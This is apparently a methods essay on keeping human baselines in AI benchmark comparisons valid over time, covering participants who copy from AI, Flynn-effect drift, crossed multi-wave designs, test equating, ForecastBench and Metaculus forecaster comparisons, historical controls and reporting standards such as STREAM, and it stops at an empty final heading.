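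Baselines from small groups are particularly unreliable. In one study of scientific definitions, two raters looked for factual errors in the output of three systems. The error rates, counting only errors both raters agreed on, were 16%, 33% and 67%. With two new raters, the rates were 57%, 51% and 54%, and the large difference between systems disappeared. A reader who saw only the first set of percentages would have had no warning of this.

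### Different people, different pay

A new human score can differ from an old one even if both are correct, because the second study rarely recruits from the same group. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser tried to repeat ratings of the fluency of machine-written text. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its participant pool, and they could not reproduce the results. Their participants were more inclined to prefer one system's text over the other's.

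Pay can change too. ReproHum used a common procedure to set fair pay, so its raters may not have earned the same as the original raters. The two Switchboard services from one company show how much results can vary with price. Recruitment and incentives may also explain some of the large differences between human scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

Researchers can separate these causes only by varying one at a time. If a new group scores ten points higher than the old one but was also paid twice as much, researchers can't tell from the scores whether people improved or tried harder. Paying some new participants the old rate would help, if the researchers still know what it was.

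### Participants who use AI

Participants in re-tests may now get their answers from AI, a problem the original studies mostly didn't have. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West repeated an older text-summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2023. They used keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model.

Suppose people alone would get 70% of a set of questions right and an AI model would get 95%. If 30% of participants copy the model's answers, the measured human score will be

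0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 77.5%.

The new baseline is 7.5 points too high, which hides AI progress. On questions that are easier for people than for AI, copying from AI would make the baseline too low. Either way, copying moves the human score towards the model's, so the comparison is partly between AI and AI.

Copying answers from a model can also make participants look more alike. Wu and colleagues found that repeated answers from GPT-5.2 varied 72% as much as human answers, and those from Claude Opus only 10% as much. If many participants consulted the same model, split-half reliability could rise even as the data became a worse record of human judgment.

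CogGym's re-runs don look heavily affected by participants copying answers from AI models. In two of the video experiments, Gemini's answers matched the original participants' very poorly (R² of 0.15 and 0.21), while the new participants' answers matched them closely (R² of 0.82 and 0.92). Widespread copying from a similar model would have pulled the new answers away from the old ones. This is weaker evidence about the text experiments, because text is easier to paste into a chatbot than video.

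In a follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that around 30% of workers used language models on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use them and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. Those tasks involved writing, where AI saves a lot of effort, so the rates may be lower for quick ratings. But the estimates date from 2023, when fewer people used AI.

Attention checks, questions meant to catch careless or automated participants, offer little protection. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered online surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of the attention checks. This shows that such agents can get through, but it doesn't measure how many take part in real studies. Supervised in-person testing is more reliable, though it costs more and reaches a narrower group of people.

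A study that compares a new system with professionals as they work today should let participants use their usual tools, including AI. But if a chart already shows an earlier score for people working without AI, the new score shouldn't replace it.

### When the population itself changes

IQ norms are the best-known example of a human baseline that went out of date because people changed. A test's publisher gives the test to a representative sample and sets the sample's average score to 100. It then scores everyone who takes the test against that sample until it collects new norms. During the twentieth century, later generations did better on the same questions, so people looked more intelligent against older norms. This is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn.

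Flynn reported in 1984 that Americans had gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or roughly three points a decade. He used studies in which the same people took two tests with norms from different years, so the difference in scores couldn't come from one group being more able than the other. People usually scored higher on the test with the older norms.

Suppose scores rise by three points a decade and a test still uses its 1990 norms, which set the average at 100. The average person in 2020 would score 109. An AI system that scored 105 that year would appear to be above the human average but would actually be four points below it. The old norms would be too low a baseline and would exaggerate AI progress, even though they were accurate in 1990.

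Psychologists still argue about how much of the rise reflects greater ability and how much reflects schooling or familiarity with tests. The cause doesn't matter for a comparison with people today, because the old average no longer describes them. Researchers also can't just add three points a decade to the old average, because scores don't always rise. In Norway, the scores of military conscripts fell among men born after the mid-1970s, so norms from the peak years would be too high for them.

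## How does testing in several waves separate real progress from spurious progress?

Flynn measured how outdated IQ norms had become by scoring the same people against both old and new norms. Changes in how AI compares with people are harder to explain, because the systems, the test and the people often all change between waves.

"Multiple-wave testing" covers several related designs, and most studies use only part of one. Re-scoring GPT-4 on the corrected WorkBench kept the model fixed while the test changed. CogGym gave unchanged experiments to new participants. The Chatbot Arena correction used frozen models to remove drift in the verdicts. Each of these measures one kind of change. The full design combines them by having old and new models take old and new versions of the items, and having new people take both versions in each wave.

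### The crossed design

Suppose in wave 1 model A scores 60 on a test and people score 72. The test's makers then repair it. In wave 2 a newer model, B, scores 78 on the repaired version, and its developer reports that AI has gained 18 points and now leads people by 6. An evaluator then fills in the missing comparisons.

| | Old test | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 68 |
| Model B | not yet run | 78 |
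| People recruited in wave 1 | 72 | impossible, as it did not exist |
| People recruited in wave 2 | 74 | 82 |

Model A hasn't changed, so its rise from 60 to 68 comes from the repair. The reported gain of 18 points splits into

(68 − 60) + (78 − 68) = 8 + 10,

which means that B is 10 points better than A and the other 8 points are spurious progress.

The lead disappears altogether. People tested in wave 2 score 82 on the repaired test, so B trails them by 4 points. The developer's figure for the lead was therefore 10 points too high, and the people's scores show where the error came from:

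(74 − 72) + (82 − 74) = 2 + 8.

The new participants did 2 points better than the old ones on the same test, and the repair added 8.

The 2 points could easily be due to chance. If each group has 50 people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 12 × √(2/50), or 2.4 points. Even a real difference would have several possible explanations, such as better pay or help from a chatbot. But the conclusion that B trails by 4 points doesn't depend on how the error divides, because it comes from comparing B with people who took the same test in the same wave.

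The evaluator can measure the effect of the repair more precisely by testing the same people on both versions, because differences in ability then cancel out. Nobody should see both versions of the same item, so half the participants can take the old version of the odd-numbered items and the repaired version of the even-numbered ones, while the other half do the reverse.

Running B on the old test as well would show whether the repair helped B as much as it helped the others. If B scores 70 there, the repair raised the score of everyone who took both versions by 8 points. If it scores 75, the repair helped B by only 3 points, perhaps because a newer model can work out what a confusing instruction means. B's gain over A would then be 15 points on the old test and 10 on the repaired one, and B would lead the new participants by a point on the old test but trail them by 4 on the repaired one,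 so no single correction could reconcile the two sets of results.

### A reading test that seemed to show a collapse

American education officials faced a similar problem in the 1980s. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils to track achievement nationwide. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes results that suggested reading ability had fallen substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds and improved slightly among 13-year-olds.

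*NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that a panel of experts attributed the steep drop in 1986 reading scores to changes in the test's design and administration. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, objected that the declines were real. NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to find out. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported that, in the new analysis, average reading scores had slipped slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and recovered by 1988. The steep drop probably appeared because the 1986 test put the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) also traces it partly to changes in the order of the material.

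Chall may therefore have been right about a small decline, and the analysts admitted that they did not fully understand the results. But the 1984 questions had stayed the same, which is a problem for anyone who plans to reuse items across waves. A question can be harder when it comes later in a booklet or after different questions. An old question could also become harder for an AI model when it appears inside a longer prompt or after different examples.

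The NAEP analysts concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Taken literally, that would forbid repairing a broken test, but their practical advice was less strict. They recommended counting new items towards the long-term trend only after using them in two consecutive assessments. The overlap lets analysts check how the new items perform before including them in the trend.

### Anchor items and equating

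Testing companies face this problem with every new form of an exam. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, uses "equating" for the methods that keep scores on a testing programme's scale as new forms replace old ones, and "linking" for relating the programme's scores to other scales. In one design he describes, one group of people takes the old form plus a set of anchor items, and a second group takes the new form plus the same anchor items. This design suits AI testing well because the two groups don't need to be equally able.

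Suppose the wave 1 group averages 70% on the old form and 65% on the anchor items, while the wave 2 group averages 78% on the new form and 69% on the same anchor items. The wave 2 group did 4 points better on the anchor items, so only about 4 of the 8 points between the two forms come from the new form being easier.

A common method, chained linear equating, does this in two steps. It first converts a score y on the new form into an anchor score a, using the wave 2 group:

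a = mean(A₂) + [sd(A₂) / sd(Y₂)] × (y − mean(Y₂)).

It then converts a into a score x on the old form, using the wave 1 group:

x = mean(X₁) + [sd(X₁) / sd(A₁)] × (a − mean(A₁)).

If all the standard deviations are equal, a score of 78 on the new form converts to 69 on the anchor, which converts to 74 on the old form.

The accuracy of the result depends on the anchor. With 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points on the anchor, the 4-point difference between groups has a standard error of 3 points. Exam boards test thousands of people, while a human baseline for AI often comes from a few dozen. Borrowing information from earlier equatings can help, but in a 2011 study by Kim, Livingston and Lewis, which appears in NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), it made equating less accurate for a new form that was much harder than its predecessor. New AI benchmarks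 are often much harder than the old ones, because the old ones had become too easy.

An equating error also spreads the way a wrong human baseline does. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that one mistake in the conversion can affect every examinee's score.

A more basic difficulty is that equating assumes one conversion works for every group that takes the exam. Testing specialists check this by computing the conversion separately for subgroups. People and models are very different test-takers, and some of the WorkBench repairs, for example, would have helped a model but not a person. If the new form is 4 points easier for people and 10 points easier for models, neither conversion can be used for both. The crossed design directly measures the change in difficulty for each group.

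### Linking benchmarks that different models took

Overlapping results can do the job of an anchor when no single test covers every model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 published and in-house scores. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

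Adding the same amount to every C and every D would not change the predicted scores, so the data alone can't fix the zero point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. This puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On WinoGrande the formula predicts about 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, a gap too small to conclude much from, but their scores differ more on harder benchmarks that both took. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

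The method requires each model to have results on at least four benchmarks, to provide the overlap. It also reduces all ability to one number, and the results that this number predicts poorly are informative. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet.

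The scale contains only models. Adding people would be risky because a single human line would combine scores from very different groups, as the AI Index chart does. To link human scores to the scale properly, the same group of people would have to take several of the benchmarks.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most developed attempt to compare AI with people who answered different questions at a different time. Its human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Every two weeks the institute poses 500 yes/no questions about the future, so there are no answers yet to leak. Half the questions come from prediction platforms (market questions), and software generates the other half from sources such as economic statistics and share prices (dataset questions).

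Forecasters give a probability p, and the basic measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. The trouble is that some questions are much harder than others. As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out, ForecastBench therefore adjusts the score on each question i:

adjusted score = BSᵢ − γᵢ + γ̄.

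Here BSᵢ is the Brier score, γᵢ is the question's estimated difficulty and γ̄ is the average difficulty.

On the main leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market's own price. Suppose the market gave an event a 60% chance and it happened. The market's Brier score is 0.16, and a forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09, which is 0.07 better. Suppose a second forecaster said 90% for a different event that the market had at 95%, and that event also happened. The second forecaster scores 0.01 and the market scores 0.0025, so this forecaster did slightly worse than the market despite having a better Brier score than the first forecaster.

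Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty by treating each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise. This works only if some forecasters answered questions from several rounds. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the two can be compared only through other models.

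Suppose people score 0.08 and an older model scores 0.12 on the 2024 questions, where lower is better. On a later set, the older model scores 0.15 and a new one scores 0.13. If the later questions are 0.03 harder, the new model's adjusted score is 0.10, which is 0.02 behind people. But a frozen forecasting model can also get worse because its knowledge becomes outdated. If that explains 0.01 of its decline, the questions were only 0.02 harder and the new model is 0.03 behind. A frozen model is therefore a less reliable measure of difficulty here than on an office task, where the right answer stays the same. ForecastBench limits the error from outdated knowledge by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

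The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024. Dominus (2026) counts 39 of them in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's public data, and finds that 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Those 57 questions carry as much weight in the overall human score as 521 dataset questions.

The gap between superforecasters and AI has since closed quickly. In October 2025 superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101. A few months later, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported a gap of 0.017. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI came top and was the first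 to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute warned that its extrapolation from 2024 "grows less reliable over time" and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The published numbers are easy to misread, because the scale itself moves. In March 2026 the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that 50 is a coin-flipper and 100 is perfect. Between April and August the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus worked out why. Before taking the square root, the leaderboard adds the average difficulty of all market questions to each forecaster's adjusted score. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 throughout, but the average difficulty rose from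 about 0.056 to 0.077:

100 × (1 − √(0.056 − 0.0173)) ≈ 80.3,

100 × (1 − √(0.077 − 0.0173)) ≈ 75.6.

The average is the same for everyone on any one date, so it can't change that date's ranking, but it can distort comparisons between dates. Cassi was a point ahead of the superforecasters on the August board. A reader who compared Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score of 80.3 would instead find the superforecasters almost four points ahead.

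Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* argues that improving AI systems are being compared with a "frozen human baseline", and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people answered each question, while the company's own smallest projects use 16 or more. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teams is fair. Testing a new wave of people working alone would update the baseline, but it would still underestimate what superforecasters can do together.

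The 2024 questions may also have happened to suit people. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the market is unsure, so a set with many uncertain questions could inflate the score of whoever answered it. Correcting for the mix of questions moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The sample size is a larger source of doubt. With 57 questions, the 95% interval for the superforecasters' margin over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, and Cassi's margin of 0.0220 is well inside that range.

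The benchmark's designers originally meant to survey people regularly. The Institute announced a second superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and only results from that round can replace the extrapolation with a concurrent baseline.

### Testing people every season

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, collects a concurrent baseline. In most seasons since 2024, a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, has answered some of the same questions as the AI bots at the same time. In spring 2026 there were 173 bots and 297 scored questions, of which the Pros answered 99. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It also chose the ten bots for the AI team by their results on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so luck on those questions didn't help a bot in the comparison with the Pros.

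The table shows the bot team's average score against the Pros, where 0 means equal accuracy and a negative number means the Pros did better. Metaculus published the figures up to spring 2026, and the last row comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
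| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (estimated from the p-value) |

Each row is a fair comparison between bots and people in that season, but comparisons between rows are less reliable because the questions changed every time. Metaculus keeps the prompt nearly constant across the many different models it runs as bots, according to its *FutureEval*. One of these bots, which ran OpenAI's o3, finished second in Q2 2025. In spring 2026 an o3 bot was still competing, but the only fixed-prompt bot in the top 20 ran GPT-5.1. That suggests the rest of the field had improved, although a rank also depends on how many bots enter.

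Metaculus and ForecastBench both put the best AI systems roughly level with strong human forecasters in mid-2026. Because the two have different weaknesses, their agreement makes the result more credible than either would alone. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes a little further, citing ForecastBench and another competition, the Metaculus Cup, to say that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top human performance. But in the summer season, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

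### What a second wave does to a surprising result

Results that attract attention in wave 1 usually look weaker in wave 2, even if nothing has changed. This is regression to the mean. A striking result tends to combine a real effect with good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next wave.

Suppose AI's true lead over people averages 0 across many benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. True differences then account for 4² / (4² + 3²), or 0.64, of the variation in measured leads. A benchmark where AI led by 10 points in wave 1 should therefore show a lead of about 6.4 points in wave 2. Someone who expected 10 might conclude that people had caught up or that the model had got worse.

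In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By April, as more questions resolved, three of them had dropped below. Good Judgment called the earlier result "noise in a small sample". But in July the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 entries above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard. A result that is mostly luck when it first appears can still hold for the next generation of models.

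The bots' improvement on Metaculus needs the same caution. Their score rose by almost 19 points from Q2 2025, their worst season, to spring 2026, but the rise is about 13 points when measured from the average of the first four seasons (−14.5). Metaculus notes that the bots' true level might have been around −15 throughout those four seasons.

Repeating a test in a second wave can screen out many results that are due to luck. If a test has a 5% chance of showing an AI lead where none exists, two independent tests will both show one only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Of 400 false claims of an AI lead, about 20 would pass the first wave and about one would pass both.

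However, the waves can easily lose their independence. If both use the same items, a set that happens to favor AI will do so in both waves. If both use the same human score, the errors in the two leads are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, both tests give the wrong result about 1.2% of the time. With a correlation of 0.97, as in the earlier example of two studies that share a human score, this rises to about 4%, hardly better than a single test.

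An evaluator needs shared items to link two waves but fresh items to confirm a claim, and can meet both needs by keeping two separate sets. A fixed anchor set puts the waves on one scale, and new items, answered by new people, test the claim.

Data used to pick a claim also can't properly confirm it. ForecastBench has hundreds of entries, and one superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price. Cassi and the superforecasters each scored significantly better than the market when tested alone, but no entry did after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus argues that these two deserve the uncorrected test because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the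 standard from the start. But the Institute singled out Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, largely on the same resolved questions, so its uncorrected result still partly reflects luck. Its results on questions that resolve later would be a cleaner test.

### Old control groups in clinical trials

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether they can test a new treatment by comparing the patients who receive it with past patients. Using these historical controls saves money and spares patients a placebo. In 1982 Sacks, Chalmers and Smith looked at six therapies that had been tested both with historical controls and in randomized trials, which assign patients by chance to the new therapy or a control group. Researchers found the new therapy better in 44 of the 56 trials with historical controls (79%) and in 10 of the 50 randomized trials (20%).

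The treated patients did about equally well whether the controls were historical or randomised. The trials' results differed mostly because the historical controls had generally done worse than the randomised ones. Adjusting for known differences between patients, where the data allowed it, hardly helped. Comparing an AI system with an old human baseline is like comparing a new therapy with historical controls, although an old baseline can be too high as well as too low.

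Drift can also be large when the treatment and the organisation stay the same. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock looked at 19 cases where an organisation had used an identical treatment in two consecutive trials. Changes in the death rate from one trial to the next ranged from a 46% fall to a 24% rise, and four were significant at the 2% level. Pocock did not reject historical controls outright, and had earlier set out conditions for using them, including the same treatment, the same entry rules and evaluation methods, and a recent trial by the same organisation.

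The debate is now about platform trials, which keep one control group running while new treatments join and leave. Patients who entered the control group before a treatment joined are non-concurrent controls for it. Suppose 30% of 100 earlier control patients recover, and 40% of 100 later ones do, because general care has improved. A new treatment with no effect joins in the later period, and 40% of its 100 patients also recover. Comparing them with the later controls correctly shows no benefit, but comparing them with all 200 controls, who average 35%, makes the treatment appear to help by 5 points.

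Including the earlier patients lowers the standard error from 6.9 points to 5.9 but adds a bias of 5 points. The typical error, which combines bias and chance, therefore rises from 6.9 points to √(5.9² + 5²), or 7.8, and the risk of wrongly declaring a benefit rises from 5% to about 21%. If recovery had improved by only 4 points between the periods, the bias would be 2 points and the typical error about 6.3, so including the earlier patients would reduce the error on average. Supporters and critics of non-concurrent controls disagree largely about how much drift to expect.

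If another treatment stayed in the trial through both periods, statisticians can also use the change in its patients' recovery to estimate the drift and remove it. The correction is right only if the drift was the same in every group. An AI evaluator who re-runs an old model but can't afford new participants relies on the same assumption. In the invented example, model A gained 8 points from the repair, so the evaluator would raise the old human score from 72 to 80 and find that B trails people by 2 points. This estimate is much closer to the true 4-point deficit than the reported 6-point lead is, but it would have been badly wrong if the repair had helped only models.

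### Where the designs break down

Anchor items have to stay secret for years, which is difficult in AI testing. An exam board can collect its booklets, but an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the computers of the company whose model is being tested. If the anchor items get into a new model's training data, the leak affects more than the scores on those items. Suppose evaluators use models' results to link two forms, and leaked answers raise the new model's anchor score by 6 points. The model then looks 6 points more able than it is, so the new form looks 6 points harder than it is, and the conversion makes the model's final score 6 points too high.

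Comparing the anchor with new, secret items can expose a leak. If people find both sets equally hard but a new model does much better on the anchor, the anchor has probably leaked. Forecasting questions avoid leaked answers, although Good Judgment notes that developers now know where ForecastBench's dataset questions come from and can train for that type of question.

Companies also withdraw old models, sometimes before anyone has thought of re-running them. If model A had disappeared before the repair, nobody could have split the 18-point gain into real and spurious progress. Models with downloadable weights are safer anchors, and using several protects against losing one. If a repair changes only the grading, an evaluator can regrade the old model's saved answers without running it again, but saved answers are no use if the repair changes the instructions.

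People who return for another wave remember questions and get used to the format, so their scores can rise without any change in their ability. Exam researchers treat this as a problem for equating, the conversion of scores between test forms. One study listed by NCME divided the people taking a licensing exam into three subgroups to see how repeat takers affected equating. Recruiting new people for each wave avoids the problem, but then any change in the human score might come from who signed up. A wave with both returning and new participants can separate the two effects, but it needs a larger sample.

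Costs grow with every wave. Testing people on two versions instead of one can double the cost, which would mean about $438,000 for a study like TasteVal. Evaluators can limit this expense by testing people on both versions of only the repaired items. Running every model on every version also becomes impractical, since ten models and ten versions make 100 combinations. Evaluators can save money by linking each wave only to the one before, but each link adds error. If every link has a standard error of 1.5 points, a chain of nine has a standard error of 4.5 points, which is more than the 4 points by which B trailed people.

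## When is an old baseline good enough, and what must be reported?

Evaluators who can't afford to test another group of people can sometimes rely on an old human score. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, compares an OpenAI model with PhD-level experts on four tests of biological knowledge. The model scored higher than every expert on all four tests. A second group of experts would have to do far better than the best of the first group to change that result.

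Reusing an old baseline also keeps a long series of results on one scale, but that doesn't help if the human baseline is off by more than the reported gap between humans and AI.

### Adding up the possible errors

An evaluator can check this without testing anyone. The method is to list the reasons why people might score differently if they took the AI's version of the test today, put an upper limit on each, and add the limits together. If AI leads people by G points, the claim survives when

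G > items + scoring + participants + standards + chance.

Each term is the largest number of points by which the change could plausibly raise the human score, or lower it if the claim is that AI trails people.

Suppose 50 people averaged 70% on a 400-question test in 2024, and two models take the current version in 2026.

| Possible change | What the evaluator knows | Limit, in points |
|---|---|---|
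| Items | The makers repaired 20 of the 400 questions. At worst, everyone failed those 20 before and would pass them now. | 5 |
| Scoring | People got 30% of answers marked wrong. A check of those answers suggests that at most one in ten deserved credit. | 3 |
| Participants | The pay was poor. The best quarter of the group averaged 78%, which a well-paid group might match. | 8 |
| Standards | The test has a fixed answer key and no ratings. | 0 |
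| Chance | Individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. | 3 |
| Total | | 19 |

The first model scores 94%. Its 24-point lead is larger than the total of 19, so the claim that it beats people like these still holds. The second model scores 79%, and its 9-point lead is too small to support the same claim. It may still be better than people, but the 2024 score isn't enough to show that.

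The sum is pessimistic because it assumes that every change reaches its limit in the same direction. If the terms were independent random errors, the evaluator could take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 10 points, and the second claim would still fail. But the errors may not be independent, since researchers in a hurry can both underpay participants and grade them inaccurately.

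The limits are judgments, so an evaluator should write them down before looking at the gap. Some differences are too large to handle this way. In Kang and colleagues' image tests, changing either the viewing conditions or the answer options moved human accuracy by 14 points or more. Few leads would remain after allowing for a difference that large, and it is better to remove the difference than to guess its size. For ratings, the standards term could be just as large, given how fast verdicts on Chatbot Arena drifted.

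A difference in test format can exaggerate a model's real lead over experts, as results from a virology test show. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 experts averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's version, which gives credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 59% on a version that asks for a single answer, an apparent lead of 37 points. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that o3 scored 44% on SecureBio's version. That cuts the lead to 22 points, although the two versions also had slightly different questions.

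The easier format also hid progress between models. The older model o1 got 59% on it too, but only 35% on the harder version.

### Why the individual answers matter

The items term in the table was small because the makers repaired only 5% of the questions. When a larger share is faulty, an average score is little use, and an evaluator needs to know how people did on each question.

Suppose 20 people and one model take a ten-question test, and its makers later find that the answer key is wrong for questions 4 and 9.

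| Question | People marked right | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right |
| 2 | 85% | right |
| 3 | 80% | right |
| 4 (faulty) | 20% | right |
| 5 | 95% | right |
| 6 | 70% | wrong |
| 7 | 75% | wrong |
| 8 | 85% | right |
| 9 (faulty) | 40% | right |
| 10 | 80% | right |
| Published average | 72% | 80% |
| Average without 4 and 9 | 82.5% | 75% |

The model's lead of 8 points becomes a deficit of 7.5. The model had given the answer key's wrong answer to both faulty questions, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

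Now suppose that the makers had kept only the human average of 72%. If H is the old average and f is the share of questions removed, the average on the remaining questions must lie between

(H − f) / (1 − f) and H / (1 − f).

With H = 0.72 and f = 0.2, the range runs from 65% to 90%, so the model's corrected score of 75% could be well above or well below the human score. If only 2% of the questions were faulty, the range would be 71.4% to 73.5%, and the old average would be good enough for most purposes.

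Correcting the answer key takes more data than dropping the questions. If 75% of people chose the answer to question 4 that turned out to be right, they should get credit, but a file that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't show which answer each person chose. Records for each person also let an evaluator calculate the margin of error or rescore a subgroup. These records don't help when the makers reword a question, because nobody in the old group has seen the new wording.

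*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such records, but for models. It defines the data as the content of each item, the test conditions, the models' responses and the score statistics. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The data format links every response to exactly one model and has no place for a human participant's own answer. People appear only indirectly, through the reference answers.

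The format could be extended to human responses fairly easily. Each response would need a participant number in place of the model's name, plus the participant's group, the date, the time limit and the pay.

Some of the paper's analyses would also work on human answers. One is item discrimination, the correlation between success on one question and the score on all the others. A value near or below zero means strong test-takers do no better on the question than weak ones, often because the question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. The paper finds such questions in MMLU using models' answers. Human answers could reveal a faulty question before any model had learned to match its key.

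Kang and colleagues plan to release this kind of record for people's answers. Their data include the viewing condition, response and reaction time for each of 35,136 answers.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM (ChemBio), the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It sets separate requirements for a minimum pass and for full credit. The last column of the table compares these requirements with the text of OpenAI's September 2026 GPT-6 Astra card.

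| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also needs | GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them | Number for three of four tests, with brief qualifications; nothing on recruitment |
| Human scores | Suitable summary statistics | Margin of error, reason for the choice of statistic, differences from the AI's test | 80th percentile for three tests, a consensus score for the fourth; no margins |
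| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated people, and time actually spent | Not stated |
| No human baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the score | Support for the reason, and the main uncertainties of the alternative | For three newer tests, thresholds informed by a survey of 14 experts; no reason for leaving people out |

McCaslin and colleagues want all of this in the model report itself, even if another organisation tested the people. Citing SecureBio's paper for the 36 virologists, as OpenAI did, would therefore not be enough. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises developers to describe participants' biology expertise and their experience with the AI being tested.

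The missing details affect how far the human lines can be trusted. One of OpenAI's lines is the 80th percentile of 12 experts. Even if those 12 were a random sample, there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all of them fall below the true 80th percentile, which would make the line too low. With 36 experts, the chance is negligible.

The test with no stated number of experts is harder to interpret. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, and its human baseline of 80% comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer many questions fully for safety reasons. When OpenAI counted those questions as correct, the score rose to 90%. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so they differ in how 16 questions were counted. Excluding those 16 gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

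OpenAI's upper figure makes sense for a safety decision, where underestimating a model is the worse mistake. But it is poor evidence that the model knows more than experts, because the scoring term alone is larger than the gap between the model's score and the experts'.

Earlier reports had gaps too. Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped write STREAM, compared reports on three models from spring 2025. The reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave human scores for the virology test, while Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini was ahead of experts on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. They noted that the human line they had added for the virology test was too low, because the virologists had taken the harder version.

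Three reports from 2025 and one from 2026 are too few to show how far developers comply today. The Astra card gives human scores for all four of its laboratory-skills tests, but readers can't tell how long the experts had or whether they could search the internet.

### Objections to collecting and publishing more

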